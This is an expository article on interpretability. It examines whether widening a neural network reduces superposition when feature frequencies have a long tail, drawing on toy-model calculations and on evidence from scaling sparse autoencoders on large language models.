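# Whether Wider Neural Networks Reduce Superposition When Most Features Are Rare

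## Superposition, width and what would count as relief

Superposition is the storage of more features in a layer of a neural network than the layer has dimensions. A layer turns each input into a list of $m$ numbers, its activations, which form a point in an $m$-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in that space, such as the text being in French or the picture containing a dog's snout. Only $m$ directions can all be at right angles to one another in $m$ dimensions, so if a network represents more than $m$ features, some of their directions must overlap, and reading off one feature then picks up traces of others. This makes it hard to work out what a network computes by looking inside it, because single neurons stop corresponding to single properties.

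There are two views on whether widening a network reduces superposition. On the capacity view, superposition occurs because a layer has too few dimensions for the features worth storing. The data contain a limited number of these features, so each added dimension reduces the overlap until every feature can have a direction that doesn't overlap with the others. On the long-tail view, the supply of features never runs out. Most features are rare, and for every rare feature there is a rarer one that would still reduce the network's error slightly. A wider layer stores more of these features, so they overlap as much as before.

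Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which introduced the subject's standard model, left open whether superposition should go away with enough scale, remain a constant fraction of the represented features, or even increase, and what one would have to assume about the features in each case. They observe that a language model might benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing, and they often imagine an infinite number of features whose importance shrinks towards zero. Yet they also expect any given feature to get its own neuron in a large enough network, provided that features differ in importance. These expectations are compatible because each feature may get its own neuron at some network size, even if no size is large enough for all of them.

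### Features, directions and neurons

Researchers don't agree on how to define a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human would find interpretable, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They write with the third in mind. That definition is awkward for a question about width because it assumes that a large enough network gives each feature its own neuron. A looser definition, a property of the input that the network represents, avoids this assumption.

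Saying that a network "represents" a feature usually means that it has a direction for that feature. In a linear representation, feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ in activation space, and when several features are present with values $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the activations are the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. For example, in word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender had its own direction. The idea that networks generally work this way is a well-supported hypothesis, and the arguments about width depend on it throughout.

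How much a feature matters in training depends on its frequency and its importance. Its frequency $p_i$ is the probability that it is active, meaning non-zero, on an input, and features are sparse when these probabilities are small. The sum of all the $p_i$ is $E$, the expected number of features active at once. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) ran their main experiments on width with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on an average input. Importance is the weight that an error on the feature carries in the network's loss, the quantity that training reduces. A very rare feature can still have high importance. Low importance reduces the loss from dropping a feature. Low frequency does too, but it also reduces the loss from keeping the feature, because a feature that is seldom active seldom interferes with the others.

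A neuron is a single coordinate of a layer. Researchers call it monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones.

### The toy model

In a real network nobody knows the true list of features, so Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data for which they had written the list themselves. Each input $x$ consists of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each $x_i$ is zero with probability $1 - p_i$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses $x$ into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

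$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and its $i$-th column is the direction $W_i$ of feature $i$. The same matrix, transposed, does the reading. The vector $b$ holds one adjustable constant per feature, the bias, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance $I_i$:

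$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Putting the first equation into the second shows what the network reads for feature $i$ just before the ReLU:

$$\lVert W_i\rVert^2 x_i \;+\; \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j \;+\; b_i$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. A feature $j$ contributes to the interference only if the feature is active on this input and its direction is not at right angles to $W_i$. A larger width $m$ leaves room to make the products $W_i \cdot W_j$ smaller, but also to represent more features, each of which adds a term to the sum.

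After training, a feature may have its own dimension, share dimensions with others, or have been dropped, in which case $W_i$ has a length near zero. Without the ReLU, sharing never helps, so the network keeps the $m$ most important features at right angles and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of varying importance and kept its width at two dimensions while varying the sparsity. When the features were always active, the two most important each got a dimension and the other three were dropped. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

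On the capacity view, widening a network should give features that had shared dimensions their own. On the long-tail view, the network should instead use the added dimensions to represent features it had previously dropped, and those features would share dimensions.

Two further terms, "weak superposition" and "strong superposition", describe a whole network. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses "weak superposition" for the state in which the network represents only the most frequent features and ignores the others, as when three features out of six fill three dimensions without interference. In strong superposition, nearly all the features have directions, and the directions overlap. Networks can also fall between these two states. Guo and colleagues trained networks that left out some features but still packed the rest more than one to a dimension.

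### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition has two features and one dimension. If $W = (1, -1)$ and the biases are zero, the features point in opposite directions along a line. The network then stores one number, $h = x_1 - x_2$, and reconstructs the features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Stored $h$ | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
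| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 0) |

When only the first feature is active, it interferes with the second, whose reading is −0.8 instead of 0. The ReLU sets that negative number to zero, which removes the error. The same happens when only the second feature is active. When both are active, they partly cancel and the ReLU can't correct the error, so both readings in the last row are 0.5 too low. If the two values were equal, $h$ would be zero and the network's output would be the same as for an input with neither feature active.

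So the scheme fails only on coincidences, and coincidences between rare features are very rare. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, work this out for features that are simply on or off, each independently on with probability $p$. Both are on with probability $p^2$, and the share of each feature's variance that the ReLU reading explains is $1 - p/(1-p)$. That comes to about 89% for $p = 0.1$ and 99% for $p = 0.01$. (Storing one feature perfectly and giving up the other produces the larger total error whenever $p$ is below one half.)

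Without the ReLU, the best linear reading explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, because the stored number varies equally with both. Interpretability researchers often look for a feature by fitting a linear reading of this kind, called a probe, to a network's activations. In this example, a probe would get a mediocre score on both features, even though the network itself recovers them almost perfectly. The number of features a dimension holds therefore depends on the method used to read them.

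With more features, some of the interference is positive, and a plain ReLU doesn't remove it. In the pentagon, a feature active at full strength gives a reading of about −0.81 on each of the two features opposite and about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. The network also learns a negative bias, which pushes small positive readings below zero so that the ReLU removes them too, but the bias also shrinks the true readings somewhat.

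### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons hard to avoid, because a layer that represents more features than it has neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents two features, one along each axis, so that each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each neuron responds to both features and is therefore polysemantic. The directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere, and the dot product of the activations with either direction returns that feature's value exactly.

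For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. A rotation changes what each neuron responds to but preserves the angles between directions.

Whether the hidden layer's axes are meaningful depends on the architecture. In the toy model above they are not, because the output depends on $W$ only through the products $W_i \cdot W_j$. Rotating $W$ leaves the output unchanged, so training does not favor aligning features with the axes. Applying a ReLU or a similar function separately to each coordinate of the hidden layer breaks that symmetry and creates what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. This favors aligning features with neurons but does not guarantee it.

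### Three things called width

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has a width in two different places, and the tools for studying it have one more.

The residual stream is the vector that runs through the whole network. Every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. Its dimension is the width $m$ in the strict sense. It has no privileged basis, so it corresponds to $h$ in the toy model, and asking whether one of its coordinates is monosemantic makes little sense, though we can still ask whether its features overlap.

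Each layer contains a block with its own hidden layer, where an elementwise nonlinearity acts on every coordinate. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses "neuron" only for these coordinates, taken just after the nonlinearity, and not for those of the residual stream. An engineer can raise the neuron count $k$ without changing $m$. The toy network in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) has an extra linear layer so that the number of neurons can vary independently of the number of features and the input dimension.

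The remaining width is the dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on a finished model's activations to express them as sparse sums of learned directions. The dictionary is the set of these directions. It is usually far larger than the layer under study, and Elhage and colleagues thought that large language models might need one a thousand or more times larger. Enlarging the dictionary may reveal rarer features, but it does not change the model or how much its features overlap.

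### Three measures of relief

"Less superposition" can mean at least three things, and an experiment on width usually measures only one of them.

**Features per dimension** is the ratio $r/m$, where $r$ is the number of features the network represents. Above 1 there is superposition. Counting $r$ takes a convention, since directions can have any length. Guo and colleagues use a participation ratio,

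$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \lVert W_i\rVert^4}$$

which equals 10 if ten directions share one length and all the others are zero, and which largely ignores directions that are merely close to zero. The ratio $r/m$ measures crowding. It does not tell how much harm the crowding does.

**Interference per feature** measures the harm. One can begin with geometry: Elhage and colleagues project all the other features onto the direction of feature $i$ and add up the squares,

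$$\sum_{j \neq i} (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. The result is 0 for a feature at right angles to every other. At 1 or above, some group of other features can activate the direction as strongly as the feature itself. The opposite pair scores exactly 1, and for rare features it worked almost perfectly, so the geometric score only gives the potential for trouble. The actual error depends also on which features are active together, and on what the nonlinearity filters out. The same set of directions is nearly harmless with one feature active per input and useless with a hundred.

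**The share of features with a neuron of their own** matters to anyone hoping to interpret a network neuron by neuron, and it applies only where neurons exist. Another experiment by Elhage and colleagues shows how much this share can change while network size stays fixed. They trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features of decreasing importance. When features were active on every input, each neuron served a single feature. When features were active 1% of the time, some neurons still served a single feature, mostly the most important ones, while others were highly polysemantic. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. In the intermediate cases, many neurons had one primary feature and a few weaker ones, so a researcher who looked only at a neuron's strongest activations would think it was monosemantic.

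The fraction of neurons that are monosemantic can be very different from the fraction of features the layer represents. A layer of 10,000 neurons could be perfectly monosemantic and still represent only 1% of a million features, having dropped the rest.

Width may improve one of these measures without changing another. Suppose that a network's residual stream doubles in dimension and the number of features it represents also doubles. The number of features per dimension stays the same, but the feature directions can be closer to orthogonal in the larger space. If no more features are active at once than before, the interference on each feature then falls roughly as $1/m$. Similarly, adding a block of neurons might give many features a neuron each while leaving the residual stream that feeds the block as crowded as before. Later layers can read a feature accurately whenever interference is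 low, whether or not any neuron is monosemantic.

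## How long the tail of rare features is

Whether engineers could make a layer wide enough for all its features depends on how quickly feature frequency falls with rank. If the ten-thousandth most common feature is almost never active, a few thousand dimensions are enough for nearly everything that occurs on a typical input. But if the ten-millionth is still occasionally active, and millions of others are about as common, the rare features together can make up a large part of what a network has to represent, even though each is negligible alone.

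### What a network without overlap leaves out

Consider a network that gives each of the $m$ most frequent features its own dimension and drops the others. Suppose that frequencies follow a power law, with $p_i$ proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, and that the list of features never ends. For a tail exponent $\alpha$ above 1, the share of all feature activations that the network misses is approximately

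$$\frac{\sum_{i>m} p_i}{\sum_{i} p_i} \;\approx\; \frac{m^{-(\alpha-1)}}{(\alpha-1)\,\zeta(\alpha)}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha)$ is the sum of $1/i^{\alpha}$ over every whole number $i$. If features are equally important and take similar values when active, this is also the network's remaining error, as a share of the error it would make by representing nothing.

| Tail exponent $\alpha$ | Missed at $m$ = 1,000 | Missed at $m$ = 10,000 | Missed at $m$ = 1,000,000 | Extra width that halves the remainder |
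|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 47% | 38% | 24% | 1,024 times |
| 1.2 | 22% | 14% | 6% | 32 times |
| 1.5 | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.08% | 4 times |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.006% | 0.00006% | 2 times |

The last column, $2^{1/(\alpha-1)}$, grows very quickly as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At $\alpha = 2$, the tail is too short to matter for a network of ordinary width. At $\alpha = 1.2$, a network with 10,000 dimensions needs 320,000 to halve what it still misses.

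These figures are probably too low for a network in which many features are active at once. No probability can exceed 1, so a pure power law with $\alpha = 1.2$ allows an average of at most 5.6 active features per input. For the average to be higher, the most frequent features must be about equally common, and the power law must start further down the list. If the ten most frequent features are always active and the power law starts at the tenth, about 60 features are active on an average input, and 10,000 dimensions miss 21% of them instead of 14%. Halving the missed share still takes 32 times the width.

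If the tail is exponential, with $p_i$ proportional to $\exp(-i/400)$, a network with $m$ dimensions misses a share $\exp(-m/400)$ of the activations, which is 8% at 1,000 dimensions and less than 0.005% at 4,000. Every 277 added dimensions halve the missed share, however wide the network already is, so the capacity view is right in this case. But below about 550 dimensions, the network misses more activations with this exponential tail than with the $\alpha = 1.2$ power law, because the first few hundred features of the exponential are almost equally common. A researcher who looked only at narrow networks could therefore mistake a light tail for a heavy one.

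### When the number of features decides

With $\alpha$ at or below 1, the sum of the frequencies has no limit, so an endless list would put infinitely many active features on every input. Either the list ends at some number $n$ or the frequencies eventually fall faster. The share that a network misses then depends on $n$. At $\alpha = 1$ it is roughly

$$\frac{\ln(n/m)}{\ln n}$$

A network with 1,000 dimensions misses half of the activity if there are a million features, and two thirds if there are a billion. With $n$ features, a network needs $\sqrt{n}$ dimensions to miss only half of the activity and $n^{3/4}$ to miss only a quarter. For a million features, cutting the missed share from half to a quarter takes about 32,000 dimensions instead of 1,000.

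When $\alpha$ is below 1, the share of activity the network misses is roughly $1 - (m/n)^{1-\alpha}$, which depends on the width as a fraction of all the features. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a network with room for 1% of the features misses 90% of the activity, and it needs room for a quarter of them to miss only half. The capacity view can still hold in this range because the number of features is finite, but widening the network relieves superposition only when the width is already comparable to that number.

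### The exponent in trained toy networks

All this assumes that training finds that arrangement. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* tests the assumption on a version of the toy model with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100. It controls the amount of superposition with weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Enough weight decay drove the directions of rare features to zero and left the network in weak superposition. A reversed version, which pulled every direction towards length 1, produced strong superposition.

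In weak superposition, the loss closely matched the total frequency of the features that the network had dropped, multiplied by the mean square of an active feature's value. It was slightly higher than predicted because the networks did not always keep exactly the most frequent features. The researchers picked the nine combinations of tail exponent and weight decay whose trained weights came closest to the ideal of giving each of the first $m$ features its own dimension. All nine had $\alpha$ above 1, and their loss fell with width as a power law with an exponent close to the predicted $\alpha - 1$.

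The researchers chose these nine because they resembled the ideal, so the result confirms the exponent where the ideal holds but does not show how often training reaches it. Too much weight decay, for instance, made networks drop features they had room for. Results from larger networks, with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, supported the finding that the loss depends on the shape of the tail. In weak superposition, the loss followed a power law when the feature frequencies did (with $\alpha = 1.2$), but not when they fell exponentially or linearly. In strong superposition, the shape of the tail mattered much less.

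The tail also looks lighter when the list of features is finite. With $\alpha = 1.2$, a network of 1,024 dimensions misses about 10% of the activity if there are 10,240 features, and 22% if there are infinitely many. Toy experiments in which $n$ is only ten times $m$ therefore understate how much activity a network would miss with a much longer tail.

### Token frequencies

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* treats each token as a feature, so feature frequencies can be counted directly in real text. The researchers ran the tokenizers of four model families (Pythia, OPT, Qwen2.5 and GPT-2) on four text collections, including web pages and books. They counted a million tokens for each pairing and fitted a straight line to log frequency against log rank. The tail exponent was close to 1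 for every pairing. This agrees with Zipf's law, which says that the $i$-th most common word in a text is roughly $1/i$ times as frequent as the most common.

An exponent of 1 is awkward because the share of activity missed by a network of a given width then depends entirely on $n$. By the formula above, a network of 4,096 dimensions without overlap would miss 23% of the activity of a 50,000-token vocabulary. It would miss 60% of the activity of a billion concepts with the same exponent.

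Tokens give little help in choosing between those two cases. Engineers fix the size of the vocabulary before training, so the length of the token list reflects their choice. Tokens also don't match concepts one to one, since "Golden Gate Bridge" takes several tokens and "bank" has several meanings. Each position in a text holds one token, but a network may represent its topic, language, tone and grammatical role all at once. Finally, a sample of a million positions will most likely miss a token that occurs once in ten million, so the measurement covers common and moderately rare items but not the part of the tail on which the two views disagree.

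### What larger dictionaries found

The model's own features would be a better guide than tokens, and in 2024 two laboratories tried to extract them in large numbers with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary, with most of the weights set to zero. Researchers call these directions latents and hope that each one corresponds to one feature of the model.

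Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. Some latents were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. These made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents.

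The team then tested which concepts had a latent. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and estimated how often each name occurred in text. They gave the model a short phrase naming each concept and recorded the five most active latents. The model wrote a description of what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept.

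Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. Templeton and colleagues extrapolate that a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

This rule also provides evidence about the tail exponent. If a dictionary with $N$ latents picked up features strictly in order of frequency, its rarest feature would have a frequency proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. Between 1 million and 12 million working latents, that frequency would fall 12-fold for $\alpha = 1$ and about 20-fold for $\alpha = 1.2$. When the team divided by the number of working latents, the three curves roughly coincided, which fits an exponent near 1. The team speculates that there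 is a connection with Zipf's law.

The researchers trained the autoencoders on text similar to the model's training data, so if a concept had no latent, either the model might not represent it or the autoencoder might have seen it too rarely. In one case, the autoencoder clearly missed concepts that the model represented. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

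Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. Their method keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input and sets the others to zero. With some changes to the training, it left only 7% of the latents dead, so nearly 15 million were in use. This suggests that the dead latents in the Anthropic dictionaries were due more to difficulties in training than to a shortage of features to represent.

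They also measured how the reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows. One part of the error shrinks as a power law in the number of latents, and the rest remains however many latents are added. Their fitted constants for GPT-4 give the shrinking part an exponent of about 0.16 when 32 latents are active per input, and about 0.22 when 128 are. Halving that part takes 70 times as many latents in the first case and 23 times as many in the second. If every latent stood for one feature and training learned the features in order of frequency, these exponents would equal $\alpha - 1$, so $\alpha$ would be around 1.2.

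But the part of the error that does not shrink is large. With 16 million latents and 32 active, the fit estimates this part at about 20% of the variance in the activations, compared with 10% for the part that more latents could still remove. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of it may be unstructured noise. It could also contain features so rare that their contribution barely changes over the range of sizes tested. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the reconstructed ones made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

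They found that, within a series of models built like GPT-4, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This is expected on the long-tail view, because a larger model has stored more rare features. But the comparison fixed the number of active latents at 32. If a larger model has more features active at once, its activations would also be harder to reconstruct from 32 latents, even with no additional rare features.

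### Features too rare to find

Soon after the Claude 3 Sonnet work, Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that these dictionaries had found only a small fraction of the model's features. The largest had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also discuss small coffee shops in the city and answer questions about which streets cross. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, which would mean at least a hundred times more features, each correspondingly rarer. A model might also have features for passages it has memorised, and these could be very numerous and very rare. He compared such features to dark matter because they might be the great majority and yet be impossible to observe. Anthropic asked readers to treat the informal note like remarks at a lab meeting.

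The rarest features might remain unlearned partly because of the compute required. Templeton and colleagues note that if an autoencoder must see a feature some fixed number of times to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data, so it grows as the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million working latents to a billion would then take about 7,000 times the compute. Gao and colleagues found that the data needed grew more slowly in practice, roughly as the 0.6 power of the number of latents, but they note that this cannot continue, because the data available to each latent would shrink towards zero.

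Olah's estimate is open to question because Claude can answer a question about a coffee shop without necessarily having a direction for that shop. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could identify by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State. Combined in this way, a few thousand features can specify millions of things. The number of rare facts a model knows therefore suggests an upper limit on its number of rare features, though perhaps a very loose one.

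*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activations predicts about half of the error vector, the part of the activations that the autoencoder leaves unexplained, and over 90% of its size. Larger dictionaries also mostly struggled with the same contexts as smaller ones. If the error came only from unrelated rare features, a larger dictionary should do much better on contexts whose features it had just acquired and about the same on others. The regularity of the error suggests that something besides unrelated undiscovered features contributes to it, although it doesn't rule such features out.

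### When more latents do not mean more features

A latent is a single direction, but a feature of the model may need several dimensions. The days of the week, for example, might lie around a circle in a plane, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points from a circle. As the number of latents grew from 4 to 24, each one covered a shorter arc, which they describe as tiling, and the loss kept falling slightly. Counting each latent as a feature would therefore give a total of 24 when the circle is only one feature.

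To see what tiling does to a large dictionary, Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces. If feature $i$ gets $N_i$ latents and then has a loss of $L_i(N_i)$, the best division minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(N_i), \qquad \sum_i N_i = N$$

A single latent can fully capture a one-dimensional feature that is either on or off. If all features are like this, a dictionary with $N$ latents finds the $N$ most frequent ones, and counting latents is a reasonable way to count features. Other features can be tiled by many latents. Suppose the loss on such a feature falls as $N_i^{-\beta}$, where $N_i$ is the number of latents assigned to feature $i$. The best allocation is the one where an extra latent would reduce the total loss by the same amount whichever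 feature it went to, which makes $N_i$ proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$, where $p_i$ is the feature's frequency.

If all features behave like this, the outcome depends on whether $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha - 1$. (The paper uses $\alpha$ for what is $\alpha - 1$ here.) When $\beta$ is larger, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. When it is smaller, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features found only fivefold. A single such feature can be enough to keep the number of features found far below the number of latents. In a simulation with $\alpha = 1.5$, where the most frequent feature was prone to tiling and all the others were on-off, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

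Tiling therefore competes with the long tail for the same latents, and latents go to tiling only if the tail is fairly light. If feature frequencies fell as slowly as those of tokens, representing another rare feature would nearly always reduce the error more than adding another tile. In this model, the error falls with an exponent of $\alpha - 1$ or $\beta$, whichever is smaller, so the exponent of 0.16 measured from the GPT-4 error curve implies only that $\alpha$ is at least about 1.16, and the true tail could be much lighter.

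It is unclear whether autoencoders tile real features. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point is equally far from the centre, the autoencoders benefited from at least 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05. When the distance from the centre also varied, the gains stopped after about two latents per dimension. The second case seems closer to real networks, in which a feature can be more or less intense. Olah's note on multidimensional features, in the same Anthropic update, includes intensity in its definition of a linear representation, so each point of the manifold can shrink towards zero. Michaud and colleagues regard this as probably the best argument that tiling is not a serious problem, but they leave the question open.

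They also looked for signs of tiling in existing dictionaries. If tiling occurs, neighbouring tiles should have almost parallel directions. In Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, few latents had a very close neighbour. When they checked the closest pairs in one dictionary, one latent in each pair was dead. In Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, a meaningful fraction of latents had nearly parallel neighbours, though these may just be duplicates.

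Sorting the Gemma Scope latents by how often they fire gives another estimate of the tail, with a slope of −0.74 for a dictionary of 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one of 32,000. Michaud and colleagues read these slopes as an exponent of 1.5 to 1.7, but under their own definition of the frequencies, the slopes would mean tail exponents of 0.57 to 0.74, in the range where the total number of features determines the outcome. Neither reading is safe, because the slope changed with the size of the dictionary, which suggests that it reflects the autoencoder as well as the model's features. Michaud and colleagues also mention that if a network's capabilities come in discrete units learned in order of frequency, the exponents of published scaling laws would imply tail exponents between about 1.07 and 1.34.

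A dictionary can also grow by dividing features that don't involve manifolds. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest. Templeton and colleagues call this feature splitting, and the sparsity penalty encourages it. Suppose a model represents "San Francisco" and "restaurant" along two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Using two latents incurs a penalty of 2. A single latent for San Francisco restaurants points along the diagonal and incurs a penalty of only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4. If the combination is common enough, the autoencoder does better with a separate latent for it. A thousand places and a thousand kinds of establishment yield a million combinations, most of them rare, so a dictionary could have a very long tail even if the model had only two thousand features.

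Shi and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several latents. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely changed from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several of these evaluations. A good score therefore does not show that the latents are the network's own features, or that the network has as many features as the autoencoder has latents.

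But larger dictionaries did not gain latents only through splitting. The two larger Claude dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, and the smallest had no counterpart there. The concept test is harder to explain away than the raw counts because the team chose the elements, cities, animals and foods in advance and checked whether each had a latent. Tiling and splitting can inflate the number of latents, but they do not easily explain why larger dictionaries had latents for rarer named things. The concept test is therefore the best evidence here for a long tail in a real language model, although it covers concepts only down to about one occurrence in ten million tokens.

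## Why training gives spare dimensions to rare features

Rare features take up added dimensions only if storing them lowers the loss. That depends on how much error a newly stored feature removes and how much error it adds to the readings of other features.

### The price of one more feature

Guo and colleagues calculate this trade-off for the toy model by comparing two layers. In the first, which has no superposition, the first $m$ features have directions at right angles to one another and feature $m+1$ has no direction. In the second, feature $m+1$ points in the opposite direction to feature $m$. In their data, an active feature's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, so its mean is 1 and its mean square is 4/3.

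If the network leaves feature $m+1$ out, the best it can do is output the feature's average value, $p_{m+1}$, on every input. Storing the feature removes the error that this guess leaves:

$$\text{gain} = \tfrac{4}{3}\,p_{m+1} - p_{m+1}^2$$

As in the earlier example of two features in one dimension, the new arrangement fails only when both are active, and both readings are then too low by the smaller of the two values. The mean square of that smaller value is 2/3, so the two squared errors add up to 4/3 on average. If the features are independent, both are active with probability $p_m\,p_{m+1}$, so

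$$\text{cost} = \tfrac{4}{3}\,p_m\,p_{m+1}$$

Dividing both by $p_{m+1}$ shows that sharing pays whenever

$$p_m + \tfrac{3}{4}\,p_{m+1} < 1$$

| $p_m$ | $p_{m+1}$ | Gain | Cost | Gain ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.0000013 | 0.000000013 | 100 |

In the last two rows, the new feature becomes ten thousand times rarer but the ratio hardly changes, because the feature's frequency multiplies both the gain and the cost and cancels. Only the partner's frequency, $p_m$, matters, and the gain is roughly $1/p_m$ times the cost. This is the best argument for the long-tail view, because it implies that a feature that occurs once in a billion inputs is worth storing if one that occurs once in a million is.

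Importance does not cancel in the same way. If errors on the two features carry weights $I_m$ and $I_{m+1}$, the same calculation for rare features favours sharing as long as

$$\frac{I_m}{I_{m+1}} < \frac{2}{p_m} - 1$$

When feature $m$ is active on 1% of inputs, sharing its dimension with the new feature lowers the loss as long as $m$ is less than 199 times as important as the new feature. Elhage and colleagues tested when features share a dimension by training networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and varied how often each feature was active from 100% of inputs down to 1%. The features shared the dimension only when they were sparse, and the switch from one arrangement to another was abrupt, as they had predicted by calculating the losses.

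### When every direction has an opposite

The same calculation applies to feature $m+2$, which can go opposite feature $m-1$, and so on until each dimension holds two features. So a layer storing only $m$ rare, independent features never has the lowest possible loss. But the calculation only justifies storing up to $2m$ features, because any further feature has to overlap positively with some of the others, and a ReLU alone does not remove positive interference.

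Elhage and colleagues found a case in which a feature was too rare to store. They trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When each feature was active on 5% of inputs, the feature vectors formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, it took up less space and its neighbours moved towards it. When they made it rarer still, its vector shrank to zero and the other four formed two opposite pairs.

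Rarity matters because of false readings. With four features in two opposite pairs, the best place left for a fifth is at 45 degrees to two of them. Whenever either of these neighbours is active, 0.71 of its value appears in the network's output as a false reading of the fifth feature. This happens as often as the neighbours are active, no matter how rare the fifth feature is. If each neighbour has frequency $p$ and the fifth feature has frequency $q$, the false readings add $\tfrac{4}{3}p$ to the loss, while storing the fifth feature reduces it by at most $\tfrac{4}{3}q$. A negative bias large enough to remove all the false readings would also remove most of the true ones.

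In a space with thousands of dimensions, the problem is much milder, because most pairs of directions are nearly at right angles and each false reading is small. A modest negative bias then removes nearly all of them. For features of equal frequency $p$ in a wide, crowded layer, Guo and colleagues' approximation gives an interference cost per feature of about

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,p\,\frac{E}{m}\,\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

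The logarithm appears because rarer features have more false readings relative to true ones, and so need a stronger bias. With 50 active features per input and 10,000 dimensions, the resulting penalty is about 2% of the gain for a feature active on one input in a thousand, and about 5% for one active on one input in a billion. The second figure applies the formula outside its assumption that the other features are equally rare. Rarity therefore puts a new feature at only a slight disadvantage when the layer is wide.

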